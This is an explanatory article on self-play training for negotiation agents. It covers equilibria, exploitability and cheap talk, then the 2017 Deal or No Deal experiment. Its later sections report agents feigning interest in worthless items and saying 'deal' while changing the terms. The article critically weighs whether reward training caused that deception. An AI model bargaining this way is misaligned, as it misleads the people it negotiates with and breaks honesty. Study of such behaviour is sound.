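# Self-play training of negotiation agents and its effects on honesty, language and exploitability

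## Self-play and why bargaining is hard for it

Self-play is a way of training a program to play a game by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. It needs no human opponents, so with a simulator of the game and a rule for scoring the result, the program can generate as much practice as the hardware allows. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, count programs for poker, Go and chess among its best-known successes.

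Negotiation seems like an obvious next game for self-play, because human practice partners are slow and expensive. A negotiation agent is a program that bargains, in ordinary language or in formal offers, over how to divide something of value. Researchers at Facebook trained such agents in 2017, others moved on to the board game Diplomacy, and more recently large language models have learned to bargain in similar ways. The results have been much more mixed than in chess, and most of the reasons already show up in games small enough to solve by hand.

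### Learning from people and learning from a score

An agent that uses language chooses one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the situation and the words so far, and then picks one. This rule for choosing words is the agent's policy. Training shifts the probabilities by changing the model's parameters, the numbers used to compute them.

Imitation shifts them with recorded human conversations. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the loss

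L = − Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, situation),

where the wᵢ are the words that a person actually used. The loss falls as the model gives those words higher probability. A model that has learned only in this way is an imitation model. It should bargain roughly as well as the people in the data, and nothing in its training favours a good deal over a bad one.

Reinforcement learning starts from results. The agent plays a complete game with its own words and receives a single score r at the end. In the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, the loss is

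L = − r Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, situation).

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses both losses. They are nearly the same formula, except that in the second the words come from the agent and the sum is multiplied by the score, r. A positive r makes every word of that game more probable next time, and a negative r makes every word less probable. In the paper's experiment, a speaker described one of two pictures, a listener guessed which one, and r was 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. In bargaining, r is typically the value of the deal, often minus an average of recent scores so that r is negative for a poor deal.

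The agent receives its reward, r, only once, at the end of the negotiation. If the deal is good, a false claim in the agent's second message gets the same credit as a thank-you in its fifth, and it takes many games to distinguish what helped from what was incidental. Unless the designer includes truthfulness or good grammar in r, they affect the reward only through their effect on the deal.

Whether the words still look human is a separate measurement, and a common choice is perplexity. Take a model of human text, run it over N words, and compute

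perplexity = exp( − (1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every word with certainty. A perplexity of 20 means that it was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. An agent's perplexity on human dialogue measures how well it predicts what people say. Researchers can also use a separate model of human text to compute the perplexity of the agent's own messages, which measures how ordinary they are.

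Agents trained together can give an ordinary English sentence an extra meaning that no English speaker could recover from it. In one version of the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written. For one pair of pictures it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both, so a human listener could only guess. The listener that had trained alongside the speaker picked the right picture.

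### Four arrangements under one name

Whether two agents can develop a private meaning like that depends on which agents trained together and whether both were learning. Researchers use "self-play" loosely, for at least four such arrangements.

In self-play, both sides can learn at the same time, either because one policy plays both seats or because two initially identical copies each update as they play. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) calls the simplest form naive self-play and describes it as the oldest. Because both sides are changing, they can develop any habit that suits the pair. The picture game, in which the speaker and listener have different jobs but learn together, is an extreme example. A speaker trained without human language data reached 98 percent success with its own listener on the harder pictures, while human listeners reading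 the same messages got 50 percent, which is chance.

In another setup, only one side learns, against a partner whose parameters are fixed. The partner is often an imitation model, and the learner often starts as a copy of it, which is why people still call this self-play. Facebook's 2017 agents were trained this way. The pair cannot develop a new code because the partner cannot change. However, the learner can keep adapting to that partner's weaknesses throughout training, and other opponents may not share them.

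Some self-play schemes train the agent against frozen copies of itself from earlier in training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best version so far, according to *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020). Other schemes pick an old version at random. Training against earlier versions is meant to keep the agent from cycling through the same strategies. A rock-paper-scissors player that trains only against its latest version learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a StarCraft program, connects this kind of training to fictitious self-play, an older procedure that approaches equilibrium by learning the best response to past play.

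Finally, a population of agents can learn together. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar was trained in a growing league of varied agents that played one another. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents population training as the way to extend self-play to games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of one family of population methods, contrasts them with self-play and argues that a diverse set of opponents can make the result more robust. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies the same family as self-play. Because the term is used differently, a claim like "self-play made the agent deceptive" is of little use unless the reader knows which partners the agent trained with.

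### What works in chess and poker

Self-play suits two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses, because of a property of their equilibria. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) points out that when self-play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

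Player 1's average payoff is u₁, and player 2's is −u₁. Player 1's payoff at an equilibrium, v, is called the value of the game. Player 1's equilibrium policy gets at least v against any opponent, including opponents absent from training. If some opponent could hold player 1 below v, player 2 would have profited by adopting that opponent's policy, so the original pair of policies would not have been an equilibrium.

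Equilibria are also interchangeable. Suppose that one training run ends in the equilibrium (A₁, A₂) and a separate run ends in (B₁, B₂). Then

u₁(A₁, A₂) ≤ u₁(A₁, B₂) ≤ u₁(B₁, B₂) ≤ u₁(B₁, A₂) ≤ u₁(A₁, A₂),

because at each equilibrium player 2 has already pushed u₁ as low as it will go and player 1 has pushed it as high. The chain ends where it began, so every term is equal, and A₁ does exactly as well against B₂ as against its own training partner. Two laboratories can train in complete isolation and their programs will still play each other competently.

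This makes it possible to grade a pair of policies with one number. Exploitability is how much an agent loses to the best possible opponent, compared with equilibrium play. *Student of Games* (2021) gives the formula

Expl(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max over π₂′ of u₂(π₁, π₂′) ].

The first term is what a perfect opponent would win from π₂, and the second is what a perfect opponent would win from π₁. At equilibrium the terms are v and −v and cancel. Anywhere else the sum is positive. (*Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) leaves out the half, so figures from different papers may differ by a factor of two.)

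The guarantee applies only at equilibrium, which plain self-play does not always reach. In a small grid game in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), the policies kept cycling. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that policy gradient with a suitable regularising term does approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Convergence is therefore the main difficulty in chess-like problems, but a bargaining agent can still negotiate badly after its algorithm has fully converged.

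### Splitting ten points

Suppose two players have 10 points to divide. A coin toss decides who has the role of first speaker. Each player then commits to a demand without knowing the other's. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

One training run settles on convention A, in which the first speaker asks for 7 and the second asks for 3. Another run settles on convention B, which is the reverse. Both are equilibria because the best response to a demand of 7 is to ask for 3, and vice versa. An agent that plays with its own copy takes each role half the time, so it averages 5 points with no points wasted. Both runs have succeeded by every measure available during training.

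Now pair an agent from one run with an agent from the other.

| First speaker | Second speaker | Demands | Points each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| B | B | 3 and 7 | 3 and 7 |
| A | B | 7 and 7 | 0 and 0 |
| B | A | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3, with 4 wasted |

Each agent gets 0 in one role and 3 in the other, an average of 1.5, down from 5. Equilibria still exist here, and self-play finds them easily, but they are not interchangeable, and an equilibrium policy is not guaranteed to earn its equilibrium value against every opponent. An opponent that deviates from equilibrium can push the agent below that value, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game, and may also severely reduce its own payoff.

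A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if both sides use it. Researchers test whether agents depend on conventions with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs and compare the scores with those the agents get with their own partners. Agents can fail this test even when their interests don't conflict. Hu and colleagues built a game with ten levers in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learned to pull the same 1-point lever as their partners and scored perfectly in training, but failed with agents from other runs, which had picked different levers. Two strangers do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the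 example of robots that learn separately whether to swerve left or right and will crash in half their encounters. In the cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents signalled to each other by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and with an unfamiliar partner they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

Any sensible designer would have the agents in the ten-point example ask for 5 each, which works because the game is symmetric. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) reserve the term "bargaining problem" for games with several efficient equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences, and they show that an even split is no longer the obvious choice once the parties' situations differ. In one of their games, the players can coordinate on an outcome worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, or on an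 outcome worth 2 to each. A designer who wants the largest total would pick (4, 1), while one who cares most about the worse-off player would pick (2, 2). Tossing a fair coin between them gives (3, 1.5) on average, which maximises the product of the average payoffs, another respectable standard of fairness. Designers who never consult each other could reasonably choose any of these.

Stastny and colleagues then found that separately trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one cooperative outcome to aim for. In the asymmetric bargaining games, the agents' scores fell a little when both had trained toward the same idea of fairness and sharply when their ideas differed. Disagreement over the terms of cooperation therefore caused most of the loss, at least in games this small.

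Self-play can succeed outside two-player zero-sum games. MacQueen and Wright note that self-play programs have beaten professionals at poker with more than two players, where no guarantee applies. They suggest that such a game may resemble a set of separate two-player games, each with a constant total payoff, in which an agent that is safe overall is also fairly safe against each rival. Bargaining is unlikely to fit this pattern, because the players can destroy the total payoff by failing to agree. Self-play can also fall short in zero-sum games with more than two players. In two simple games of this kind in *Securing Equal Share* (2024), no version of self-play reliably secured an equal share in the worst case.

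### The exploiter's gain and the victim's loss

The zero-sum formula for exploitability doesn't work here because it relies on the two players' payoffs summing to zero. For convention A, it gives (7 + 3)/2 = 5, even though neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* has a version that avoids this. It takes each player's gain from switching to the best possible policy while the others stay put,

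Δᵢ = max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π),

and averages over the players. (The symbol π₋ᵢ stands for everyone except player i.) Convention A now scores 0, as an equilibrium should. But consider the first speaker, fixed on a demand of 7, when the opponent decides to ask for 10. The first speaker drops from 7 to 0. The opponent drops from 3 to 0. Nobody gained, and the victim lost everything. MacQueen and Wright measure that side of it separately, as vulnerability:

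Vulᵢ = uᵢ(s) − min over s₋ᵢ′ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ′),

the agent's payoff with its training partners minus its payoff with the worst partners in some chosen set. For the first speaker under convention A it is 7.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's best gain equals the agent's worst loss. In bargaining the two can differ, for instance when goods are worth different amounts to different people. An exploiter may talk an agent out of a book that is worth 1 point to the exploiter and 6 to the agent. A large gain gives a selfish opponent a motive to attack, while only a spiteful or incompetent opponent would cause a large loss that gains it nothing. Any report of exploitability in bargaining should therefore give both figures. It should also state which opponents the test allowed, since the worst imaginable opponent can always refuse every deal.

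Making an agent more flexible does not remove the problem, because a flexible agent is easier to exploit. Stastny and colleagues built agents that switched to the partner's idea of fairness when they detected a mismatch, and cooperation between agents that had not trained together rose considerably. But an agent that will accept either of two standards ends up accepting the other agent's terms whenever that agent accepts only one. Stubborn agents avoid this but often fail to reach deals with each other. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between cooperation and exploitability as fundamental.

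### Talk that costs nothing

People facing the ten-point problem would talk first. Much of what they said would be cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. "I really need the books" fits this definition, but a signed contract doesn't because it binds the people who sign it.

Cheap talk affects payoffs only by changing what the listener believes. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker gains nothing by choosing words carefully and may as well produce noise. If the speaker produces noise, the listener is right to ignore it. Each policy is a best response to the other, so together they form an equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, that this equilibrium exists in every cheap-talk game, even when the speaker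 and listener have the same interests.

In a zero-sum game with cheap talk, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling. If a message helped the listener choose better, the speaker would lose exactly what the listener gained, and so would send something else.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed communication between parties whose interests partly conflict. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a car, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to estimate it as accurately as possible, and the seller wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. The seller can't credibly report the exact quality, because a seller whom the buyer believed would always add a little. But the seller can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the buyer responds with estimates of 0.15 and 0.65. A seller whose car is exactly 0.3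 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and every other seller does better with the true message. If the seller's bias rises to 0.25, only "babbling" is left, in which messages convey no information about quality. In general, the closer the two sides' preferences, the more the messages can convey.

Bargaining falls in this middle ground because both sides want a deal but each wants better terms for itself. Farrell and Rabin cite *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1988), among others, for the point that talk can make a difference there. They also offer two tests of whether a message deserves belief. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I will ask for 7" passes both tests in the ten-point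 game, although the conflict remains if both players announce it. "I really need the books" fails the first test because a bargainer may want the other side to believe it even when it is false.

In equilibrium, negotiators can use any code that both sides understand. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low. People don't do this, because they share a language and start from the usual meaning of a sentence. They also lie less than their incentives would predict. A model trained to imitate people may pick up both habits from its data. Reinforcement learning on the score of the deal does nothing to preserve either habit, and a partner that is learning at the same time can adapt to whatever replaces them.

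This leaves three questions about any agent that learned to bargain through self-play. Did it learn to make false claims about what it wanted or would do because they got it better deals? Did it use words with their ordinary meanings, or with meanings that only its training partner had learned? How much could an opponent from outside its training take from it, and how much could the agent lose against that opponent?

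## The Deal or No Deal experiment of 2017

Researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory built some of the first agents that learned to bargain in ordinary English. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected thousands of negotiations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then tried to make the network bargain harder, either by reinforcement learning on the points it won or by having it plan ahead before each message. Both methods worked well against the network trained only to imitate. The gains mostly disappeared against people, because people were willing to leave without a deal.

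### Books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and must divide it by typing messages to each other. Each player has a private value for each kind of item. The two sets of values differ, but the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10.

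In one of the paper's examples, the pool is one book, one hat and three balls. The book is worth 6 to the agent, the hat 4 and each ball 0, while to the person they are worth 3, 1 and 2. If the agent takes the book and the hat and the person takes the balls, the agent scores 10 and the person 6. Both do worse if the person takes the book and leaves the rest, since the agent then scores 4 and the person 3. Each knows only their own values, so they have to find the better split by talking.

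When one player marks the deal as agreed, each separately enters the division they think they settled on. If the entries conflict, both score 0. The players may also give up after ten turns, again for 0 each. A misleading message can therefore raise the sender's score, but one so confusing that the partner enters a different division leaves both with 0.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, produced 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios. They earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for the maximum score. They reached a deal in 80.1 percent of the dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, warn that poor incentives in crowdsourcing can push workers toward short, easy negotiations. This matters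 here because every later stage of training drew on these dialogues.

Researchers have continued to use the game since 2017. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained language models on it through self-play, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses it to train a language model against a separate partner. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) cites the 2017 work as foundational.

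### Imitating the crowdworkers

The researchers turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's seat. An example starts with six numbers, g, which give the count of each kind of item and its value to that player. Then come the words of the conversation, x, with markers for who wrote each turn, and finally the agreed division, o. A recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, learned to predict the words. A second part of the network read the complete dialogue and predicted the division. The loss covered both:

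L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₀ … xₜ₋₁, g) − α Σ log p(oⱼ | x₀ … x_T, g).

The first sum is the ordinary imitation loss. The second is the loss on the division, which the researchers weighted by α = 0.5. Nobody labelled the messages as offers, refusals or questions, so the network had to learn what it needed from raw text. It also learned to predict both players' words, which let it simulate a whole conversation.

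The imitation model conceded too easily. Lewis's slides on the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, give an example in which a player announces that they will take everything and the model replies that this sounds good. This happens partly because the model favours probable messages. There are only a few ways to accept an offer and very many ways to make another one, so an acceptance is often the more probable message even when a counter-offer would earn more.

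### Training on points

For reinforcement learning, the researchers made two copies of the imitation model, A and B. The copies bargained over a random scenario until one of them ended the dialogue, and each then entered a division of the items. A received its score as a reward, or 0 if the entries conflicted, and a REINFORCE update then changed A's parameters while B's stayed fixed. A trained on 4,086 of these conversations.

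In each update, the weight on a word that A had written was

R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) (r − μ),

where μ is a running average of past scores, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. If the average so far is 6, a deal worth 8 counts as 2 and a failed negotiation as −6. The factor γ^(T−t) reduces the credit for early words. In a dialogue of 50 words, about the average length of the human ones, the first word gets only about 8 percent of the credit that the last one gets. A false claim near the start therefore gets less credit than it would in plain REINFORCE.

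Agent A trained throughout against agent B, a fixed model that imitated crowdworkers. In its announcement, Facebook described the model as practising "against itself" and explained further down the page that the second model was fixed. The researchers kept B fixed because the agents had diverged from human language when both were updated.

A's English can still decay when B is frozen, because A is rewarded for any string of words that B will accept. So after every four reward updates, the researchers made one supervised update, using a batch of 16 examples from the human data to adjust A so that the people's words became more probable. If each conversation produced one reward update, the whole run included about 1,000 supervised updates. The human dialogues served as an anchor, meaning a dataset or model of human behaviour that the training keeps the agent close to.

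This anchor pulls on strategy as well as on language, because the same parameters produce both. A human dialogue in which someone writes "ok, deal" to a middling offer teaches A how people phrase an acceptance, and it also teaches A to accept middling offers. Kwon and colleagues ran into the second effect in a version of the game where agents exchange coded moves, such as "propose" or "disagree", in place of sentences. Their agents with interleaved supervised updates stayed closer to the starting model than agents trained on reward alone, but they could be too willing to compromise. Kwon and colleagues also varied the schedule, from a supervised update after every reward-trained negotiation to a single one near the end of training. Pure imitation and pure reward training formed rough outer limits for the results. (They had deliberately trained these agents on a less varied subset of the human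 data, which probably made the effect stronger.)

The ratio of one supervised update for every four reward updates falls between those limits, but the 2017 results don't show that it was the best ratio. Lewis noted in his slides that the reward training was sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose by hand. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) separated the meaning of a message from its wording, one of several later attempts to train the two separately.

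### Planning with rollouts

The second method leaves the parameters alone and changes how the agent chooses a message. Lewis and colleagues called it dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the agent does the following:

1. It samples 10 candidate messages from its own model.
2. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation 5 times, writing both sides.
3. At the end of each simulation, it predicts the division and works out how many points that division would give it. It multiplies the points by the probability that the model assigns to the division, because the players score nothing if their entries differ.
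4. It averages the results for each candidate and sends the message with the highest average.

The agent simulates 50 endings for every message it sends. If the simulations for a counter-offer end well, the agent can now send it even if the imitation model would rarely have chosen it.

The simulated partner is the weak point because its replies come from the agent's own network, whose only inputs are the agent's values and the conversation so far. The network estimates how a typical crowdworker would answer, and it learned from people who reached a deal four times out of five.

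### Good scores against the imitator, lost deals with people

The researchers tested four agents on scenarios not used in training: the imitation model, the reward-trained model, and each of these with rollouts. Each agent played against the imitation model and against people on Mechanical Turk. The researchers told the people they were talking to other humans, and few seemed to realize they were not. In the table below, the agent's points come first in each pair. A failed deal counts as 0 except in the last column.

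| Agent | Points against imitation model | Deals reached | Points against people | Deals reached | Points against people, agreed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
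| Reward training with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

The left half shows how exploitable the imitation model was. An opponent with both reward training and rollouts scored 8.3 against it, 2.9 more than another copy of the model did, while the model's own score fell by 1.3. Both differences are lower bounds, because a better opponent might have done more damage. The opponent gained more than the imitation model lost, partly because more negotiations ended in a deal and partly because the share of deals that were Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither side could have gained without the other losing, rose from 49.6 to 74.8 percent.

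The agent with reward training alone scored 4.3 points against people, below the 4.7 of the imitation model it started from. With rollouts added, it scored 4.6 to the person's 4.2 and was the only agent to finish ahead of its human partners. Its score was still no better than the imitation model's. It finished ahead because its partners scored much less than the imitation model's partners did. Only 57.2 percent of its dialogues ended in agreement, against 76.5 percent for the imitation model. Together the agent and the person averaged 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 when the agent was the imitation model and about 12 when two people bargained with each other.

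Lewis and colleagues concluded that the goal-based methods outperformed imitation with people too. That holds for the gap between the agent's score and the person's, and for agreed deals, where the strongest agent averaged 8.0 points. However, counting only agreed deals makes a stubborn agent look better, because it excludes the people who resisted it most. With failed deals included, only rollouts on the original imitation model, at 5.2 points, scored higher than imitation alone. The paper's table has no margins of error, so I wouldn't put much weight on a gap of 0.4 points in either direction, but the drop in agreement is much larger.

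Facebook announced that its best agent had matched human negotiators. That is a fair description of the average scores, 4.6 for the agent and 4.2 for the humans, but it omits that four in ten negotiations ended with nothing for either side.

### Why people walked away

The strongest agent's dialogues with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model's. Much of the extra length was repetition. Lewis and colleagues found that the goal-based agents tended to rephrase the same demand each turn. In one conversation from Lewis's slides, the agent sends the same message four times, claiming the balls and the hat. The person asks whether it is reading what they write, then ends the negotiation without a deal.

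Repeating a demand works well against the imitation model, which tends to give in, but people often preferred 0 points to capitulating. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the simulated partner, both in training and in rollouts, did not capture this well. The agent scored 0 when a deal failed, but it met too few refusals in training to learn when a demand would cause one.

Holding out is sometimes right. In the example with one book, one hat and three balls, the person asked for the book and offered everything else. The agent insisted on the book and the hat, and the person ended up with 6 points instead of the 3 their own proposal would have given them. A skilled negotiator would hold out in that case and give way in others, but the training partner gave the agent little reason to learn when to do each.

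Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, tested this explanation on the same game by changing the training partner. They first followed the 2017 procedure, which produced a hard bargainer. Then they froze that agent and trained a new one against it, starting from the imitation model and rewarding it only for its own points, as before. Any dialogue that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both agents scored 0. Close to 100 people then negotiated with each agent.

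Conversations ended without a deal 19.8 percent of the time with the agent from the standard procedure and 9.7 percent of the time with the agent that had practised against the hard bargainer. People scored an average of 4.70 with the first agent and 6.18 with the second, while the agents' own scores did not differ significantly (5.58 and 5.90). A third agent, which practised against a partner trained to prefer equal outcomes, failed to reach a deal 24.4 percent of the time. All three agents had the same selfish reward, so the training partner accounts for a good part of the stubbornness. Chawla and colleagues also tried a partner that did not stay fixed, but training became unstable.

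Garbled English can't be the main explanation either, because the agents that Kwon and colleagues trained on coded moves also repeatedly made unfair proposals. When Kwon and colleagues updated the partner during training, the learning agent reached agreement more often than one trained against a fixed partner. Whenever the learning agent made moves that were unfamiliar to the partner, a stronger model showed the partner how to respond.

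### What happened to the English

Perplexity on held-out human dialogues rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reward training, meaning the trained agent was slightly worse at predicting what a person would write next. Lewis and colleagues treated this as a divergence from human language, but cautioned that it might reflect different strategic decisions about what to say rather than lower-quality language. For instance, an agent that has learned to refuse middling offers will give a low probability to "deal" where a person would have written it, even if the agent's grammar is good.

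A second measurement supports their caution. Each agent ranked 2,083 messages written by people, and the researchers recorded the rank of the one actually sent in that situation. The average rank was 522 for the imitation model and 518 for the reward-trained model, so reward training did no harm on this measure. It was 844 for the imitation model with rollouts. Rollouts don't change the network or its model of English, so the difference must come from choosing messages by their expected points. The researchers also read the novel messages and found that nearly all were fluent English when read individually.

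The agent with reward training and rollouts sometimes feigned interest in worthless items. It also contradicted itself within messages, opening with "deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer, which annoyed the people it was talking to. Lewis and colleagues noted that in the human data, such openings usually come at the end of a negotiation, and the partner rarely replies with more bargaining. They suggested the model may have learned that an offer is more likely to be accepted if it starts with "I agree".

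## Feigned interest and the private language story, 2017 to 2018

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. About six weeks after Facebook announced the work, news outlets around the world reported another result from the same project, that two agents stopped using normal English when they trained together. Both claims have some basis in the experiments, but there is little published evidence for either.

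### Asking for worthless books

The paper's example of deceit comes from the agent with both reward training and rollouts. The agent and a person are dividing four books, two hats and a ball. The agent gets 5 points for each hat and nothing for the books or the ball. The person gets 1 point for each book, 2 for each hat and 2 for the ball.

The agent opens by offering the person the ball in return for everything else. The person refuses. The agent then asks for only the hats, and the person accepts.

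| Division | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Opening demand: agent takes the books and hats | 10 | 2 |
| Final deal: agent takes the hats | 10 | 6 |
| One hat each, everything else to the person | 5 | 8 |

The agent lost nothing by giving up the books, but the person may have thought they had won a real concession. If the agent had asked for only the hats from the start, the person might have held out for one of them.

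The opening message contains no false statement. It misleads only if the person infers that the agent wants the books, which is a natural inference. Facebook described it in the announcement: if you say you want the ball, you must value it highly. The person's reply was arguably less honest than the agent's demand. They wrote that the ball was not going to give them anything, although it was worth 2 points to them. (They may just have meant that 2 points was too little.)

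The agent made a misleading demand and got a perfect score, but it is much harder to show that it learned to make such demands because they led to higher scores.

Lewis and colleagues reported "numerous cases" of feigned interest, but they didn't give a count or report how often the imitation model or the crowdworkers did the same thing. This comparison is essential because many people haggle by asking for too much and then backing down. When the imitation model played against a copy of itself, 76 percent of its messages appeared word for word in the human dialogues it was trained on. An agent that started from this model could easily have inherited the habit of opening with a large demand.

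The reward would then have done little to remove the habit. The opening demand and the final deal are both worth 10 points to the agent, so asking for the books hurts it only if the request leads to a worse deal or to none. Its training partner was a model that conceded too easily. An agent could keep asking for worthless items throughout training simply because doing so reduced its reward very little.

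Lewis and colleagues, however, wrote that the crowdworkers were generally honest, so a deceptive message would have a low probability under the imitation model. An agent that chooses messages by their expected points could still pick one. On this view, deception appeared because the agent was optimising for points rather than merely copying people.

There is a difficulty with this argument as applied to rollouts. The planner chooses among 10 messages that it samples from the agent's own model, so it can't select a message that the model never proposes. If a message has probability p each time, the chance that it appears at least once among the 10 is

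1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

For p = 1 percent this is about 10 percent, and for p = 0.1 percent it is about 1 percent. The researchers' sampling method also made improbable words even less likely. Rollouts can therefore make a fairly common tactic much more common, but they will seldom produce a very rare one. Reward training could have raised a rare tactic's probability first. Testing that would require the rates of feigned interest before and after training, and Lewis and colleagues published neither.

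Facebook's researchers didn't measure the crowdworkers' honesty either. The company's announcement called feigned interest a tactic that "people use regularly", which seems to conflict with the claim that it was rare in the data. Both could be true, since people may regularly bluff when buying a car but not in a task that pays 15 cents. But if the crowdworkers did bluff, the model had examples to copy.

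Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave a further argument in Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*. "No human programmed that behavior!" he said, adding that the team had no annotations for this kind of strategy. This rules out a hand-written bluffing rule, but the agents could still have learned the behavior by imitation, which needs no annotations.

The paper also presents deceit as a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about another agent's beliefs, and cites research on how late children learn it. But the agent could do well just by estimating which messages tend to come before good deals, without representing what the other side believes about the books, and its messages would still mislead a person.

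A fairly easy way to test the question is to count how often each of the four agents, and the crowdworkers, asked for an item worth 0 to them and later gave it up. One could then replace those openings with honest requests and see whether the final scores fell. Lewis and colleagues released their code and data, so anyone can do the count for the human side. Without these figures, the evidence supports only the claim that the agents sometimes made misleading demands and that their reward gave them no reason to avoid doing so. It does not establish that training made them more deceptive than the people they imitated.

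### Saying "deal" and changing the terms

The agents' habit of saying "deal" and then making a counter-offer is a clearer case of a false message, because the agent announces an agreement that doesn't exist. Yarats and Lewis described a version in which the agent appears to confirm the partner's offer while changing it. For example, the partner offers two hats, and the agent replies that this is fine and that it will take three.

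Yarats and Lewis found this behaviour only in models that used rollouts, which points to planning as the cause. Planning could produce it because little bargaining followed the word "deal" in the human dialogues. The simulated partner therefore tends to stop bargaining after a message containing the word, even if the message also contains new terms. The simulations end in an agreement on those terms, so the candidate gets a high average score and the agent sends it.

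A real person notices the extra hat and objects. If the person doesn't notice, the two sides enter different divisions and both score 0. The trick therefore works only against a partner that notices and accepts the new terms. Yarats and Lewis observed that it worked against their models and expected it to frustrate people.

They did not report how often this happened, and they used a redesigned network, so their observation is only suggestive evidence about the 2017 agents. If it does apply to those agents, changing the reward would not have been enough to fix the problem, because even a model trained purely by imitation could start announcing false agreements once it planned against a simulated partner that was too easily satisfied.

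### What happened when both agents learned

The private language story began with the paper's brief remark that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". Lewis and colleagues included no transcript from those runs, no measurement of the divergence and no success rate. Facebook repeated the point in its announcement and added that the agents had developed their own language for negotiating.

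A transcript appeared a few days later in an article by Adrienne LaFrance in The Atlantic. The linguistics blog Language Log dates the article to 20 June 2017 in its post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. A copy survives as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), in which two agents named Bob and Alice exchange twelve messages. Bob's are variations on "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice's mostly start with "balls have zero" and then repeat "to me" over and over.

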